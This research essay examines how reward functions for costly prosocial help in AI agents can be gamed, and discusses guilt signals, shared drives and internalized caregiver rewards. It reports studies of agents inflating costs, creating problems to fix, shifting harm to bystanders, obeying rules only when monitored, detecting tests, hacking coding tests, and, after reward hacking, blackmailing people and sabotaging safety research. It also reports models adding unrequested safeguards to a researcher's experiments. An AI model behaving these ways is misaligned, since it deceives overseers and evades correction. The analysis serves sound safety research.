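Guilt also comes after the act, so it can discourage a second tap but not the first. Qwen agents with a memory of past guilt tapped the grid 3.9 times per run, or about once each. An agent that has just tapped the grid is already at the maximum *G* of 10, so tapping again on the next turn keeps *G* high for longer but can't raise it. If a developer trained an agent to keep *G* low, the agent might learn to do all its tapping on consecutive turns.

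Mohammadi and Yavari regard the late arrival as an advantage. When they described the feelings in the prompt from the start, some agents planned to tap the grid and then give power away to relieve the guilt. For Qwen under scarcity, this method left three times as many taps as the internal signals did. But the two methods worked about equally well for Gemini under scarcity, and when power was plentiful, describing the feelings in advance led to fewer taps in both models. It also led to more gifts in every comparison. Qwen agents that started with 30 units made 19.4 gifts per run, though nobody needed the power.

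It is also unclear whether the agents responded to a simulated feeling or to an instruction. Telling a model that it has an impulse to fix its mistake is close to telling it to fix the mistake, much as Rehm's note about duty came close to telling agents how to vote. A useful control would be to send a plain reminder at the same moment that the agent has just harmed people. If that worked equally well, the language of guilt would be unnecessary.

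### Satisfaction for standing at a table

An agent that stands at the discussion table and does nothing has a satisfaction of 5 after one turn, 9 after two and the maximum of 10 after three. An agent that gives its power away also reaches 10. In the formula, the size of the gift doesn't matter and receiving counts the same as giving, so two agents could keep each other fully satisfied by passing a single unit back and forth.

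The published results don't show whether any agents exploited this, because none of the study's metrics counts turns spent at the table. They suggest that agents weren't making token gifts, since under scarcity the average gift was about 4.5 units for Gemini and 3 for Qwen. The most suspicious case is Qwen with satisfaction only and plenty of power. Its messages rose from 5.6 to 14.3 per run and its taps fell from 19.7 to 4.3, but it made only one gift in ten runs. Agents that gathered at the table for the good feeling would behave like this, but so would agents that just talked more, since they can send messages from anywhere.

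These agents had little reason to look for the loophole, because no training rewarded them for being satisfied. If a developer used *S* as a reward, an agent would probably discover the table quickly. Making *S* depend on how much the recipient needed the power would fix this, but a program with that information could compute *w* × *b* − *c* directly and would not need *S*.

### Sharing a partner's hunger

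The second design makes another agent's need part of the agent's own. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) trained small neural networks from scratch in a game based on experiments with capuchin monkeys. One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can't reach any. At each step, the possessor can eat or pass food to the partner. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and the episode ends in failure if either agent goes hungry for too long.

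Each agent has a drive *D*, which measures how far its body is from a well-fed state. Its reward is proportional to the fall in *D* from one step to the next. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor:

- it had only its own drive
- it could also see whether the partner was hungry
- it couldn't see this, but its drive included half of the partner's, so *D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)
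- it had both the sight and the shared drive.

Only the two versions with a shared drive learned to feed the partner reliably. Seeing the partner's hunger made no difference by itself. The pattern was the same in two larger environments, where agents had to carry food to a trapped partner or revive one too weak to move.

The 0.5 in the formula is a trade-off weight, and the shared drive is the same prosocial sum as before, with needs in place of points. Agents trained on it predictably learned to help. The more informative result is that seeing others' needs was not enough to make agents help, which suggests that giving an agent better information about those needs won't make it care about them. This conclusion is less certain for language models, which have already learned from human writing how people respond to need.

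The possessor that shared its partner's drive but couldn't see the partner's hunger passed food all the time, giving the partner more than it needed. The possessor that shared the drive and could also see the hunger was more selective, and gave more often when the partner was hungry. Neither possessor lost much in the basic game, since a well-fed possessor loses at most one chance to eat by passing food on.

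The formula does avoid one way of gaming the reward. An agent rewarded only for relieving hunger could gain by letting its partner go hungry and then feeding it. With this formula, the possessor loses reward when the partner's hunger rises and regains the same amount when it falls. Because training gives later rewards less weight, this strategy leaves the possessor slightly worse off.

### Looking away

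Yoshida and Man took the partner's state directly from the simulator, so the partner's hunger affected the possessor even when the possessor couldn't see it. Outside a simulator, an agent has to infer how others are doing from their words and behaviour, as the researchers suggest future agents should. Its distress then depends on what it pays attention to, so it can end the distress by shifting its attention.

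Let *e* be what the agent loses by looking away, such as information it would have liked to have. If helping would end the other's suffering completely, both helping and looking away would end the agent's distress, so the agent would choose the option with the smaller loss. It would help only if *c* is below both *e* and *w* × *b*. If the agent loses nothing by looking away, it never gives anything up to help, however large *w* is.

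Raising *w* can turn an agent that helps into one that looks away. Suppose the other party has 16 points of suffering, and the agent can remove 8 of them for a penalty of 3 or look away for a penalty of 9. The table shows the agent's total loss, which is the penalty plus its share of the suffering.

| | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 16 |
| Help | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| Look away | 9 | 9 |

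At *w* = 0.5, helping is best. At *w* = 1, the suffering that would remain after helping is too unpleasant, so the agent looks away. Human helpers may face the same problem when someone's troubles are too large for them to fix.

In a well-known 1981 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether people help for this kind of relief. Each of 44 students watched a young woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks that she found very hard to bear. The students could offer to take the remaining shocks in her place. If they didn't help, some could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, while others would have to watch them all. To vary the students' empathy, the researchers told some that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own and told others that they were very different.

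| Share who offered to take the shocks | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Students who thought Elaine was different from them behaved like agents seeking relief, since most helped only when they would otherwise have to keep watching her. Those who thought she was similar helped whether or not they could leave. Batson took this as evidence that empathy makes people care about the other person's welfare and not just about their own distress.

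Robert Cialdini and his colleagues disagreed, arguing that empathy makes people sad and that they help to lift their own mood. On that view, leaving the room would not have made Batson's students feel better. The disagreement matters less for designing an agent than it does in psychology, because an agent built on either explanation would keep helping when it could easily leave.

A developer could run a similar test on a trained agent by letting it mute messages from the party in need. She could make the agent give up a lot to mute them in some cases and nothing in others, then compare how often it helps. If it helps less when muting requires no sacrifice, training has probably taught it to avoid the signal. She should also vary how much the agent gives up by helping, since help that requires no sacrifice reveals little.

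### An internal copy of the caregiver

Guilt and shared hunger both depend on a formula that somebody writes in advance. In the third design, the agent learns the signal from another party's approval and keeps using it after that party has gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, present this as a model of how children keep their parents' values. The agent's utility is

*U* = *R_e* + *P* × *R_s* + (1 − *P*) × *R_i*

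*R_e* is the reward from the environment, *R_s* is the social reward from a caregiver, and *R_i* is the agent's own prediction of that social reward. *P* is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent, so the agent gets either the real social reward or the predicted one.

The agent trains the predictor while the caregiver is present. It stores each situation, the action it took and the social reward that followed, and a neural network learns to predict the reward from the situation and action. This network is much like a reward model, except that it stays with the agent and continues to train it.

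In the first test, an agent moved around a small grid, and the caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. An ordinary agent continued learning without the reward and soon stopped going to the square. The agent with the predictor kept going there. It also kept learning in grids with more obstacles than it had seen before, because judging a single step is easier than planning a whole route.

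In the second test, a boulder blocked a green agent from the square it wanted to reach, and only a red agent could move the boulder. The caregiver rewarded the red agent whenever the green one arrived. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the red agent kept clearing the way in new grids, while a version without the predictor stopped. Like the food-sharing game, this test shows that help can persist. It doesn't show that the agent would accept a large loss to provide it, because the red agent had no goal of its own to neglect.

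If the caregiver rewarded the red agent as soon as it moved the boulder, the agent would learn to value moving boulders, whether or not anyone needed to pass. This is the confusion of means with ends that Marklund and colleagues describe. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that rewarding the agent at that moment might seem more natural, since its part is then done.

### Going round in circles for internal reward

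The predictor can also be wrong. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained one on a twelfth of the usual data and put it in an agent that was looking for the green square alone. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward went up while it reached fewer squares, because it had learned to move in loops that the predictor scored highly.

A small error can cause this. In this grid, each move forward subtracts 0.045 points and turning on the spot subtracts nothing. Suppose a trip to the square takes eight moves, five of them forward. It earns 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175 points, or about 0.022 per move. If the predictor wrongly gives 0.03 for each turn on the spot, the agent earns more per move by spinning than by going to the square. The error is less than a tenth of the true reward of 0.4, but the agent can collect it on every move.

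Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the predictor's error about tenfold. If that pattern held for smaller amounts of data, training on a twelfth as many rewards would make the error several thousand times larger. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the caregiver should leave when one more reward is no longer worth providing. That is sensible if the situations the agent meets later resemble those in training. In new situations, a predictor that did well in training may still make exploitable mistakes, and the caregiver will not be there to correct them.

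An agent with a faulty predictor can earn more when the caregiver is away, so if it could influence when people supervise it, training might teach it to avoid supervision. This is another weakness of the formula, which these experiments couldn't reveal because the agent had no control over *P*. Keeping the real reward on for a random sample of episodes, outside the agent's control, would reduce this incentive and show whether the predictor had drifted.

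### Sympathy, approval and attention

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a theory of human kindness in which it is normal to look away from suffering. *Social drives 1* (2025) treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of innate rewards. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant when friends and people we admire seem happy, and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. Approval reward makes it pleasant when they seem to think well of us.

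Both rewards respond to beliefs as well as to what a person can see. Byrnes compares this to closing your eyes when there is a large spider in the room. If your brain punished only the sight of spiders, you would feel better and learn that closing your eyes solves the problem. You stay uneasy because your brain also reacts to the belief that the spider is nearby. Similarly, you can feel bad for a friend who is suffering in another country. An agent built this way would find it harder to game the rewards by looking away, because it would also have to change what it thinks about.

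But people can do that too, by thinking about something else, seeing the sufferer as less than a person, as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuading themselves that she is fine. Each of these reduces or ends the unpleasant feeling, so sympathy reward itself gives people a motive to do them. Byrnes therefore thinks the real puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is approval reward, since it is pleasant to think of yourself as a compassionate person whom others would admire. He also mentions anxiety, which holds our attention against our will, and love.

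In the terms used above, approval raises *e*, because an agent that wants to be compassionate loses something when it looks away. A familiar problem with approval from outside judges is that it rewards the appearance of care. Byrnes thinks people avoid some of this problem because they also get a little approval reward from merely imagining how they would look to others, and over the years this grows into pride, which can influence them when no one is watching. The imagined audience has much the same function as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's predictor.

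Sympathy can also lead to over-sacrifice. Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels real sympathy for teddy bears and spends resources on their welfare, even though *b* is zero. A strong wish to make one person feel better now can also harm other people, or that same person later.

This theory has not been tested as a design. Byrnes bases it on everyday behaviour and general ideas about the brain, and he says the groups of neurons it requires are partly hypothetical. DECIDE-SIM has far cruder signals, but anyone can run it and count the gifts.

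### Would it be safe in a powerful AI?

Byrnes is interested in these rewards because he expects future AI to learn much as the brain does, from a reward function that programmers write. His arguments don't directly apply to today's language models, which get most of their habits from human text. Even for those future systems, he doesn't recommend simply copying human instincts.

His main worry about sympathy alone is that a powerful AI would maximise pleasant feelings regardless of what people want. It might, for example, keep everyone permanently on heroin. People feel a weak version of this temptation when they think of secretly giving an unhappy friend an antidepressant, but approval reward usually stops them. So he wants the AI to have both rewards, with approval reward making it respect people's wishes.

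An AI that wanted approval could manipulate people into admiring it. And if people are honest mainly because they might be caught lying, an AI clever enough never to be caught would have no reason to be honest. Byrnes replies that pride doesn't work like that, since some people care how they would look to a religious figure or even a cartoon character, whom they can neither fool nor manipulate. He also says he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but hardly worries about annoying people by openly disagreeing with them. He concedes that people with unchecked power often behave badly, and that pride may need occasional contact with real disapproval to survive. He tentatively concludes that such motives can withstand a huge imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up in the right way.

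Byrnes similarly argues both for and against combining the two rewards. An AI that wanted both to maximise pleasure and to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted. But if it took pride in respecting people, it might notice what it was doing and object. Byrnes also argues that if very strong sympathy takes over and very weak sympathy has no effect, some strength in between should influence the AI without taking over. He admits that this is little help to a designer who doesn't know what that strength is. The argument also assumes that a single setting would keep working as the AI became more capable, which is far from obvious.

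Designers would also find it hard to control what the AI is proud of. They might choose whose approval it seeks, but not which of its qualities earn that approval. Seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people react at once to how the AI comes across. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a motive that isn't social. An AI that disliked being confused might come to admire others who seek the truth, and then take pride in seeking it itself. He calls this route convoluted, but the plan he currently favours relies on it. Under that plan, an AI would work out the truth about the dangers of advanced AI and tell people. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

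Readers have questioned the theory behind the plan. One asked whether people who seem to love the truth are really after status. If so, copying their motives would produce an AI that seeks status. Byrnes answered that people sometimes stand by a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. Another reader doubted that approval could explain why people began punishing norm-breakers, since punishing them earns approval only where people already see it as a sign of good values. Byrnes agreed that something else must come first and suggested ordinary anger at people who make our lives worse. If he is right, an AI with approval reward but no anger might maintain existing norms but never start enforcing new ones.

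## How an agent can earn the reward without the costly help

A careful developer measures what helping takes from the agent (*c*) and what it brings to others (*b*). She avoids the traps described so far by not rewarding warm words or flattery, signals that the agent can manipulate inside itself, or destroyed points. The agent may still earn the reward without giving the intended help, because its behaviour affects both measurements. It can overstate *c*, cause the trouble that makes *b* look large, arrange for someone else to bear *c*, or help only in the episodes that somebody checks.

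### Overstating the cost

An agent that values only its own task won't help at a cost unless someone makes up the loss. If the developer asks the agent what helping would cost and pays that amount, as long as it is no more than *w* × *b*, the agent can gain by overstating the cost. In the running example, *w* × *b* is 0.5 × 8 = 4 and the true cost is 3. The agent breaks even if it reports 3, but if it reports 4, it gains a point and the developer thinks it gave up more than it did. An agent that doesn't know the limit might report 5, and then the other party misses out on help that was worth giving.

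The agent has no reason to lie about its cost if its report can't change the price. Suppose the developer sets a price *p* = *w* × *b* = 4 before the agent reports anything. If the agent reports a cost of 4 or less, it helps and receives 4, whatever the exact figure. If it reports a higher cost, it doesn't help and receives nothing.

| True cost | If it reports 4 or less | If it reports more than 4 | If it tells the truth |
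|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Helps: 4 − 3 = +1 | Doesn't help: 0 | +1 |
| 6 | Helps: 4 − 6 = −2 | Doesn't help: 0 | 0 |

In both rows, and for any other cost, no report does better than the truth. When *c* is at most *p*, a truthful report leads the agent to help, and helping leaves it with *p* − *c*, which is never negative. When *c* is above *p*, a truthful report leads it to refuse, and helping would leave it worse off. Because *p* equals *w* × *b*, the agent also follows the original rule.

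At a fixed price of 4, an agent with a cost of 3 does equally well by reporting 1 or 3.9, so its report doesn't reveal its exact cost. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed solving this by drawing the price at random. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, an agent that reports 4 instead of 3 misses the profitable prices between 3 and 4 and loses 0.05 points on average. This gives the agent a reason to report its exact cost, but so small a loss could easily fail to affect what it learns.

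The main limit of this remedy is that the agent must value what it receives. Suppose the developer pays in computing credits, and each credit is worth only half a point to the agent. Four credits are then worth 2 points, so an agent with a cost of 3 refuses. If each credit is worth 2 points, the same four credits are worth 8, and an agent with a cost of 6 will report a cost of 4 or less to help and gain 2. During training, the developer can avoid this problem by adding the payment to the reward. After training, she can't be sure that the agent still values the payment, since researchers disagree about whether trained agents want reward. Someone other than the agent must also supply the figure for *b*, or the agent could raise its own price by exaggerating the benefit.

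The case against reimbursing reported costs rests on arithmetic so far, since none of the training experiments described above paid agents according to the costs they reported. But there is evidence that a model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what it would lose by helping. In the Procurement setting, Cassel and colleagues changed the name shown for the agent at the other purchasing desk. Claude Opus 4.8 gave money in 51% of sessions when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but in 15% when it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Further tests showed that the difference came from the label. The model usually explained that sharing was efficient when the peer was labelled as Claude, and that it had to focus on its own task when the peer was not, although its task needed the money just as much in both cases.

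### Creating the need

An agent rewarded for fixing problems can earn more by causing problems and then fixing them. Suppose an agent changes a shared settings file so that a colleague's program stops working, which takes time worth 1 point. It then repairs the file, which takes time worth another 2 points. The reward program compares the colleague's position just before and just after the repair, measures a benefit of 10 points, and gives the agent 5 points at *w* = 0.5. The agent gains 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 points from each cycle and can keep repeating it.

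The mistake is where the comparison starts. If the agent had done nothing, the colleague's program would have kept working, so *b* is 0 and the cycle is worth 0 − 3 = −3. Measuring from the start also removes an incentive for the agent to let a minor fault grow into a crisis so that it can earn more for fixing it.

Researchers have studied such comparisons in work on side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while pursuing its task. They call the situation used for comparison a baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues explain that the starting state is a poor baseline because the world changes even when the agent does nothing. An agent penalised for every departure from the starting state has a reason to stop people from changing things. The alternative is an inaction baseline, what would have happened if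 the agent had done nothing.

The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo its help. Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent loses reward for any departure from what would have happened without it, it may collect the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks. They therefore recommend a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

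A stepwise baseline is safe only if it counts harm as well as benefit. Breaking the file makes the colleague 10 points worse off, so the agent earns −0.5 × 10 − 1 = −6 for that step. It earns 0.5 × 10 − 2 = +3 for the repair, which brings the total to −3, the same as before. If the program counts only improvements, it ignores the −6 and rewards the repair. Yoshida and Man's shared-hunger formula also counted harm, which made it unprofitable to starve a partner and then feed it.

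Two agents can defeat this remedy by dividing the work. Agent A breaks the file and agent B repairs it. The file would have stayed broken if B had done nothing, so B's repair counts as a benefit of 10. Unless someone traces the damage to A, the pair gains 2 points per cycle. To prevent this, the developer would have to compare the outcome with what would have happened if neither agent had acted. That comparison becomes guesswork once agents have worked in the same company for months, because nobody knows what the company would look like without them.

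Trained agents have learned a simpler version of this cycle, in which they undo their own progress to earn a reward for making it again. The evidence comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid-based games that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. In several games, the agent earns an observed reward while the experimenter keeps a hidden score of how well it does what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the games into text for language models.

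In the game Boat Race, an agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini, without any training on the game, repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile. It carried on even after its reasoning mentioned the back-and-forth movement. Çağatan and Zhao then trained small Qwen2.5 models on the observed reward, and these learned the same loop. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, while completing laps would have earned about 50. This shows that training can lead an agent to repeat a cycle of apparent progress endlessly. It doesn't show that a trained agent will create a problem for someone else, because no colleague needed anything in this game.

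### Leaving the cost to somebody else

Help can also look as if it requires no sacrifice because the loss falls on someone other than the agent. Suppose a colleague needs machine time, and the agent can either give up its own or cancel a bystander's job. The bystander's job matters more, so cancelling it does 10 points of damage.

| | Agent | Colleague | Bystander | Reward without the bystander | Reward with everyone counted |
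|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give up its own machine time | −3 | +8 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Cancel the bystander's job | 0 | +8 | −10 | +4 | −1 |

(The rewards use *w* = 0.5 for both the colleague and the bystander.)

If the reward leaves out the bystander, training favours the option that does the most damage. The same happens when the agent spends a principal's money and the developer records only the agent's own points. A purchase that takes 3 points from a customer's budget then earns 4 instead of 1. The developer can fix this by listing every affected party, including the principal, and giving each a weight. Harm that the agent causes should probably have a higher weight than favours, which would lower the score in the last row further.

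Models already shift the harm of helping onto third parties without being trained to. In DECIDE-SIM, agents gave one another power after drawing it from a grid that supplied hospitals, and many of the favours in Choudhury and colleagues' trap tasks broke something for a third team. A reward program that measured only the effects on the giver and the receiver would have counted these harmful acts as generous, though the cases don't show that the agents had learned to shift harm in order to earn a reward.

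Cassel and colleagues also found models helping in ways that could disadvantage the person who gave them their instructions. They asked models to build experiments that might be bad for another AI system, such as by giving it an impossible task. In the experiments with impossible tasks, Claude added a way for the test subject to leave in 29% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. Nobody had asked for this, and it could change the results the researcher wanted. Such protections may be worth having if subjects can be harmed at all, but the researcher bears the loss.

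However, the models seem to have given the researcher's interests some weight. They almost never refused or redirected the tasks that Cassel and colleagues considered most valuable for safety, and most refusals were on less important tasks. Cassel and colleagues also saw no covert sabotage. Disclosure matters because a principal can reject an added safeguard only if she knows about it. A ledger could record undisclosed spending of a principal's resources as a larger cost than the same spending with permission.

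A ledger records costs only for the people someone thought to include. Costs are especially easy to miss when many people each bear a small part. If a favour delays a thousand users and costs each of them 0.01 points, the total is 10 points, but no single user's record shows anything unusual. An agent under strong training pressure will tend to find the costs that the ledger records least accurately, because it earns the most by helping in ways that impose those costs on others.

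### Helping only when watched

Training can reward help only in episodes that a person or program measures. If the agent can identify those episodes, it can earn the same reward by helping only in them as by always helping. Which behavior it learns then depends on its earlier habits and on which one it happens to find first during training.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, showed that reinforcement learning can strengthen the second kind of behaviour. They started with the open model Kimi K2.6 and used synthetic documents and example conversations to give it a goal of helping as many users as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how companies monitor their systems. Its training data never showed it acting differently when nobody was watching.

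They then trained the model in three settings, each with a company rule that limited how much it could help. In the sales setting, it had to recommend a paid plan to users who needed only the free one. In the coding setting, it had to fix certain errors for paying users and leave them in place for everyone else. In the question-answering setting, it had to withhold its own answers on biology and cybersecurity or pass the questions to a weaker model. They rewarded the model for doing good work and obeying the rule. A file showed whether a reviewer was monitoring the session, and during training a reviewer always was.

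The table shows how much more often the model obeyed the rule when monitored than when unmonitored, in percentage points.

| | Sales | Coding | Question-answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| After reinforcement learning | 95 | 61 | 43 |

In its written reasoning, the model usually gave oversight as its reason for obeying. In one example from before this stage, it weighed the harm of overcharging a charity against the harm to future users if the company withdrew the model for breaking the rule. After training in one setting, the model also behaved differently under monitoring in the other two, but not in two tests involving self-preservation.

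These results concern obedience to a rule against helping, so the model was more helpful when it was unmonitored. They don't show an agent that stops helping at a cost when unmonitored, but the same mechanism could produce one if the agent began with goals that conflicted with helping and every rewarded episode was visibly monitored. In two of the three settings, a control model without the implanted traits showed no gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour after the same training, so monitored training alone wasn't enough to create one. However, the control had received much less fine-tuning, and Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had chosen versions of the settings in which the behaviour was most likely. The full procedure worked on one other model, worked partly on another and failed on the Nemotron models.

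Absent Supervisor seems to be the most relevant gridworld game. In it, an agent can take a shortcut that its observed reward penalizes only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score always includes the penalty. All four untrained models that Çağatan and Zhao tested preferred the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was there, so they were ignoring the supervisor rather than exploiting its absence. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model typically reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on both measures without narrowing the gap of about 15 points between them.

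### Unannounced checks and models that recognise them

An obvious remedy is to check episodes at random, so that the agent can't tell which ones will be checked. If the developer checks one episode in ten, she can keep the same incentive by making the reward for the help she finds ten times as large. In the running example, the reward would rise from 4 points to 40. An agent that gives up 3 points to help then expects 0.1 × 40 = 4 points in return, so it helps every time.

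The incentive fails if the agent can guess, even roughly, which episodes are checks. Suppose it suspects a check in 80% of real checks and in 20% of ordinary episodes. When it suspects a check, it is right about 31% of the time (0.08/(0.08 + 0.18)), so helping brings an expected reward of 12.3 points, far more than the cost. When it doesn't, the probability of a check is only 2.7% and the expected reward is 1.1 points, so a purely reward-seeking agent refuses. The developer sees the agent help in 80% of the episodes she checks and doesn't see that it helps in only 20% of the rest.

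Models probably have some of the information that this would require. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using a linear probe, a simple calculation that checks for one pattern in a model's internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from an ordinary conversation, the probe correctly distinguished them more than 70% of the time at the best layer of every model. A judge found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9% of the models' responses.

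That makes silence weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test. Cassel and colleagues likewise expect that awareness of being tested may have affected their results, although their models hardly ever mentioned it. The probe may have partly detected differences in style, because the test prompts came from published benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats. A check that closely resembles ordinary work would be harder to spot. Heidari and colleagues measured whether models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones and whether they mentioned it. They didn't measure whether the models helped less in ordinary conversations.

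A developer can avoid giving such clues by choosing which episodes to check after the agent has acted. If she picks finished jobs at random and examines their records, nothing during the job can reveal the choice. She then needs a record of costs and benefits for every ordinary job, because she can no longer prepare a test with a known *b* and *c*. Choosing episodes this way would also improve training. Some episodes that looked unmonitored would earn rewards or penalties, so helping only when watched would score worse than always helping. An agent could still behave differently in a rare situation that never came up in the sample.

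### Why more training did not correct the shortcuts

In the gridworlds, agents did not abandon the shortcut as training continued. Before training, the four Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) scored poorly on both the observed and hidden measures, with no comparable gap between them. Reinforcement learning raised the observed reward and created the gap. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts, encouraging the models to explore, and showing them ten past steps instead of two. They also tried rewarding less predictable output, which made no useful difference at a low setting and produced nonsense at a high one.

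They attribute these failures to poor exploration, saying the models were competent enough to find an easy source of reward at once and so never tried anything better. That explanation fits Boat Race, where completing laps would have earned more observed reward than the loop. It fits Absent Supervisor less well, because the shortcut earned more when no supervisor was present, so an agent that had explored every path would still have taken it. To prevent this, the reward would also have had to count the harm in unsupervised episodes.

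Feedback for costly help needs to avoid two problems. The first is that an agent may never try helping, because a sympathetic refusal already earns a decent score, so the training algorithm has no successful example to reinforce. Showing the agent examples of worthwhile help first could fix this. The second is that the reward may be higher when the loss falls on a bystander instead of the agent. More examples won't help with that for long, so the developer has to change the reward.

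Training sometimes worked well when the observed reward and the hidden goal were the same, but an accurate reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In Distributional Shift, where the agent must avoid lava after the layout changes, performance improved at every model size. In Island Navigation, most models learned to walk into the water, because ending the game quickly lost fewer points than wandering around. Only one of the runs with the largest model reached the goal reliably.

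Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, had more success by restricting how training could change the model. They first trained a small model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters changed. They then trained it on mathematics problems with a loophole, allowing the parameters to change only in those directions. After two passes through the data, the unrestricted model's true performance had fallen to zero, while the restricted models scored between 0.51 and 0.53. The study is preliminary and covers only mathematics, but it again suggests starting from clean examples when training agents to give costly help.

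### When reward hacking spreads

Gaming a reward, such as by faking generosity in a training game, can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears in many situations after training on a narrow task. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, Anthropic's models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned.

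The most reliable mitigation in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model in its training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to hack the task but doesn't behave badly elsewhere. The usual explanation is that cheating with permission doesn't teach a model that it is the sort of agent that cheats. Anthropic also reported good results from preventing the hacks and from more varied safety training. Ordinary safety training on chats improved behaviour in chats but left misalignment in agentic tasks, where agents would be deciding whether to help at a cost.

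Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so the usual way to pass was to cheat. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to do things such as blackmail people to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt behaved about as well as models that never learned to cheat. Another team's replication found no measurable benefit from the method, so the benefit may depend on the model or the training set-up.

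Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, although its statements would have led a developer to expect less misalignment.

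Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. Rewarding a model for giving bad advice did lead to broad misalignment. In a separate experiment, they made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then removed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. That repair may be incomplete, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

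Nobody in these studies trained a model to fake help, so it is unclear whether faking help would spread in the same way. Inoculation, which would give the agent permission to collect the reward without helping, might keep it honest elsewhere, but the agent would still learn not to help.

Reward hacking can also spread from one agent to another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models to cheat on coding tests, then showed the resulting code to other models as reference material. In one version of the experiment, the code changed the test software so that failures appeared as passes. After seeing five such examples, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 74% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 16% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. There were fewer hacks when the coder or a separate agent reviewed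 the code, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

Hu and colleagues also found that agents assigning work to others can come to favour the ones that cheat. Similarly, in a group of helpers, an agent that hides its costs or creates the problems it solves would look better than an honest one. If the group used past scores to choose helpers, honest agents would get fewer requests.

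### What paid help reveals about motive

Even if the developer closes all of these routes and the agent really does give up points to benefit others, the reward she gives it makes it harder to tell whether it cares about them. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain why in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). They model people who do good deeds partly because they value the deed, partly for money and partly for their reputation. Observers can see the deed and the payment, but not how much each person values either.

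When nobody receives money, someone who does more good than others probably cares more. When good deeds bring a payment *y*, she may simply care more about money. Leaving reputation aside, a person's willingness to help depends on *v* + *y* × *m*, where *v* is how much she values the deed and *m* is how much she values a unit of money. If *v* and *m* vary independently across people, with standard deviations σ*v* and σ*m*, the share of the variation in willingness that comes from *v* is

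σ*v*² / (σ*v*² + *y*² × σ*m*²).

With equal standard deviations, this share falls from 100% without payment to 50% at *y* = 1, 20% at *y* = 2 and 10% at *y* = 3. Good deeds therefore improve a person's reputation less as the payment rises. Bénabou and Tirole show that this loss can outweigh the money, so that people do less good when paid.

A training reward obscures an agent's motive in much the same way, except that training also changes the agent, whereas payment in the economists' model doesn't change what people value. The help that training produces looks the same whether the agent has come to care about others, to care about reward, or just to help out of habit.

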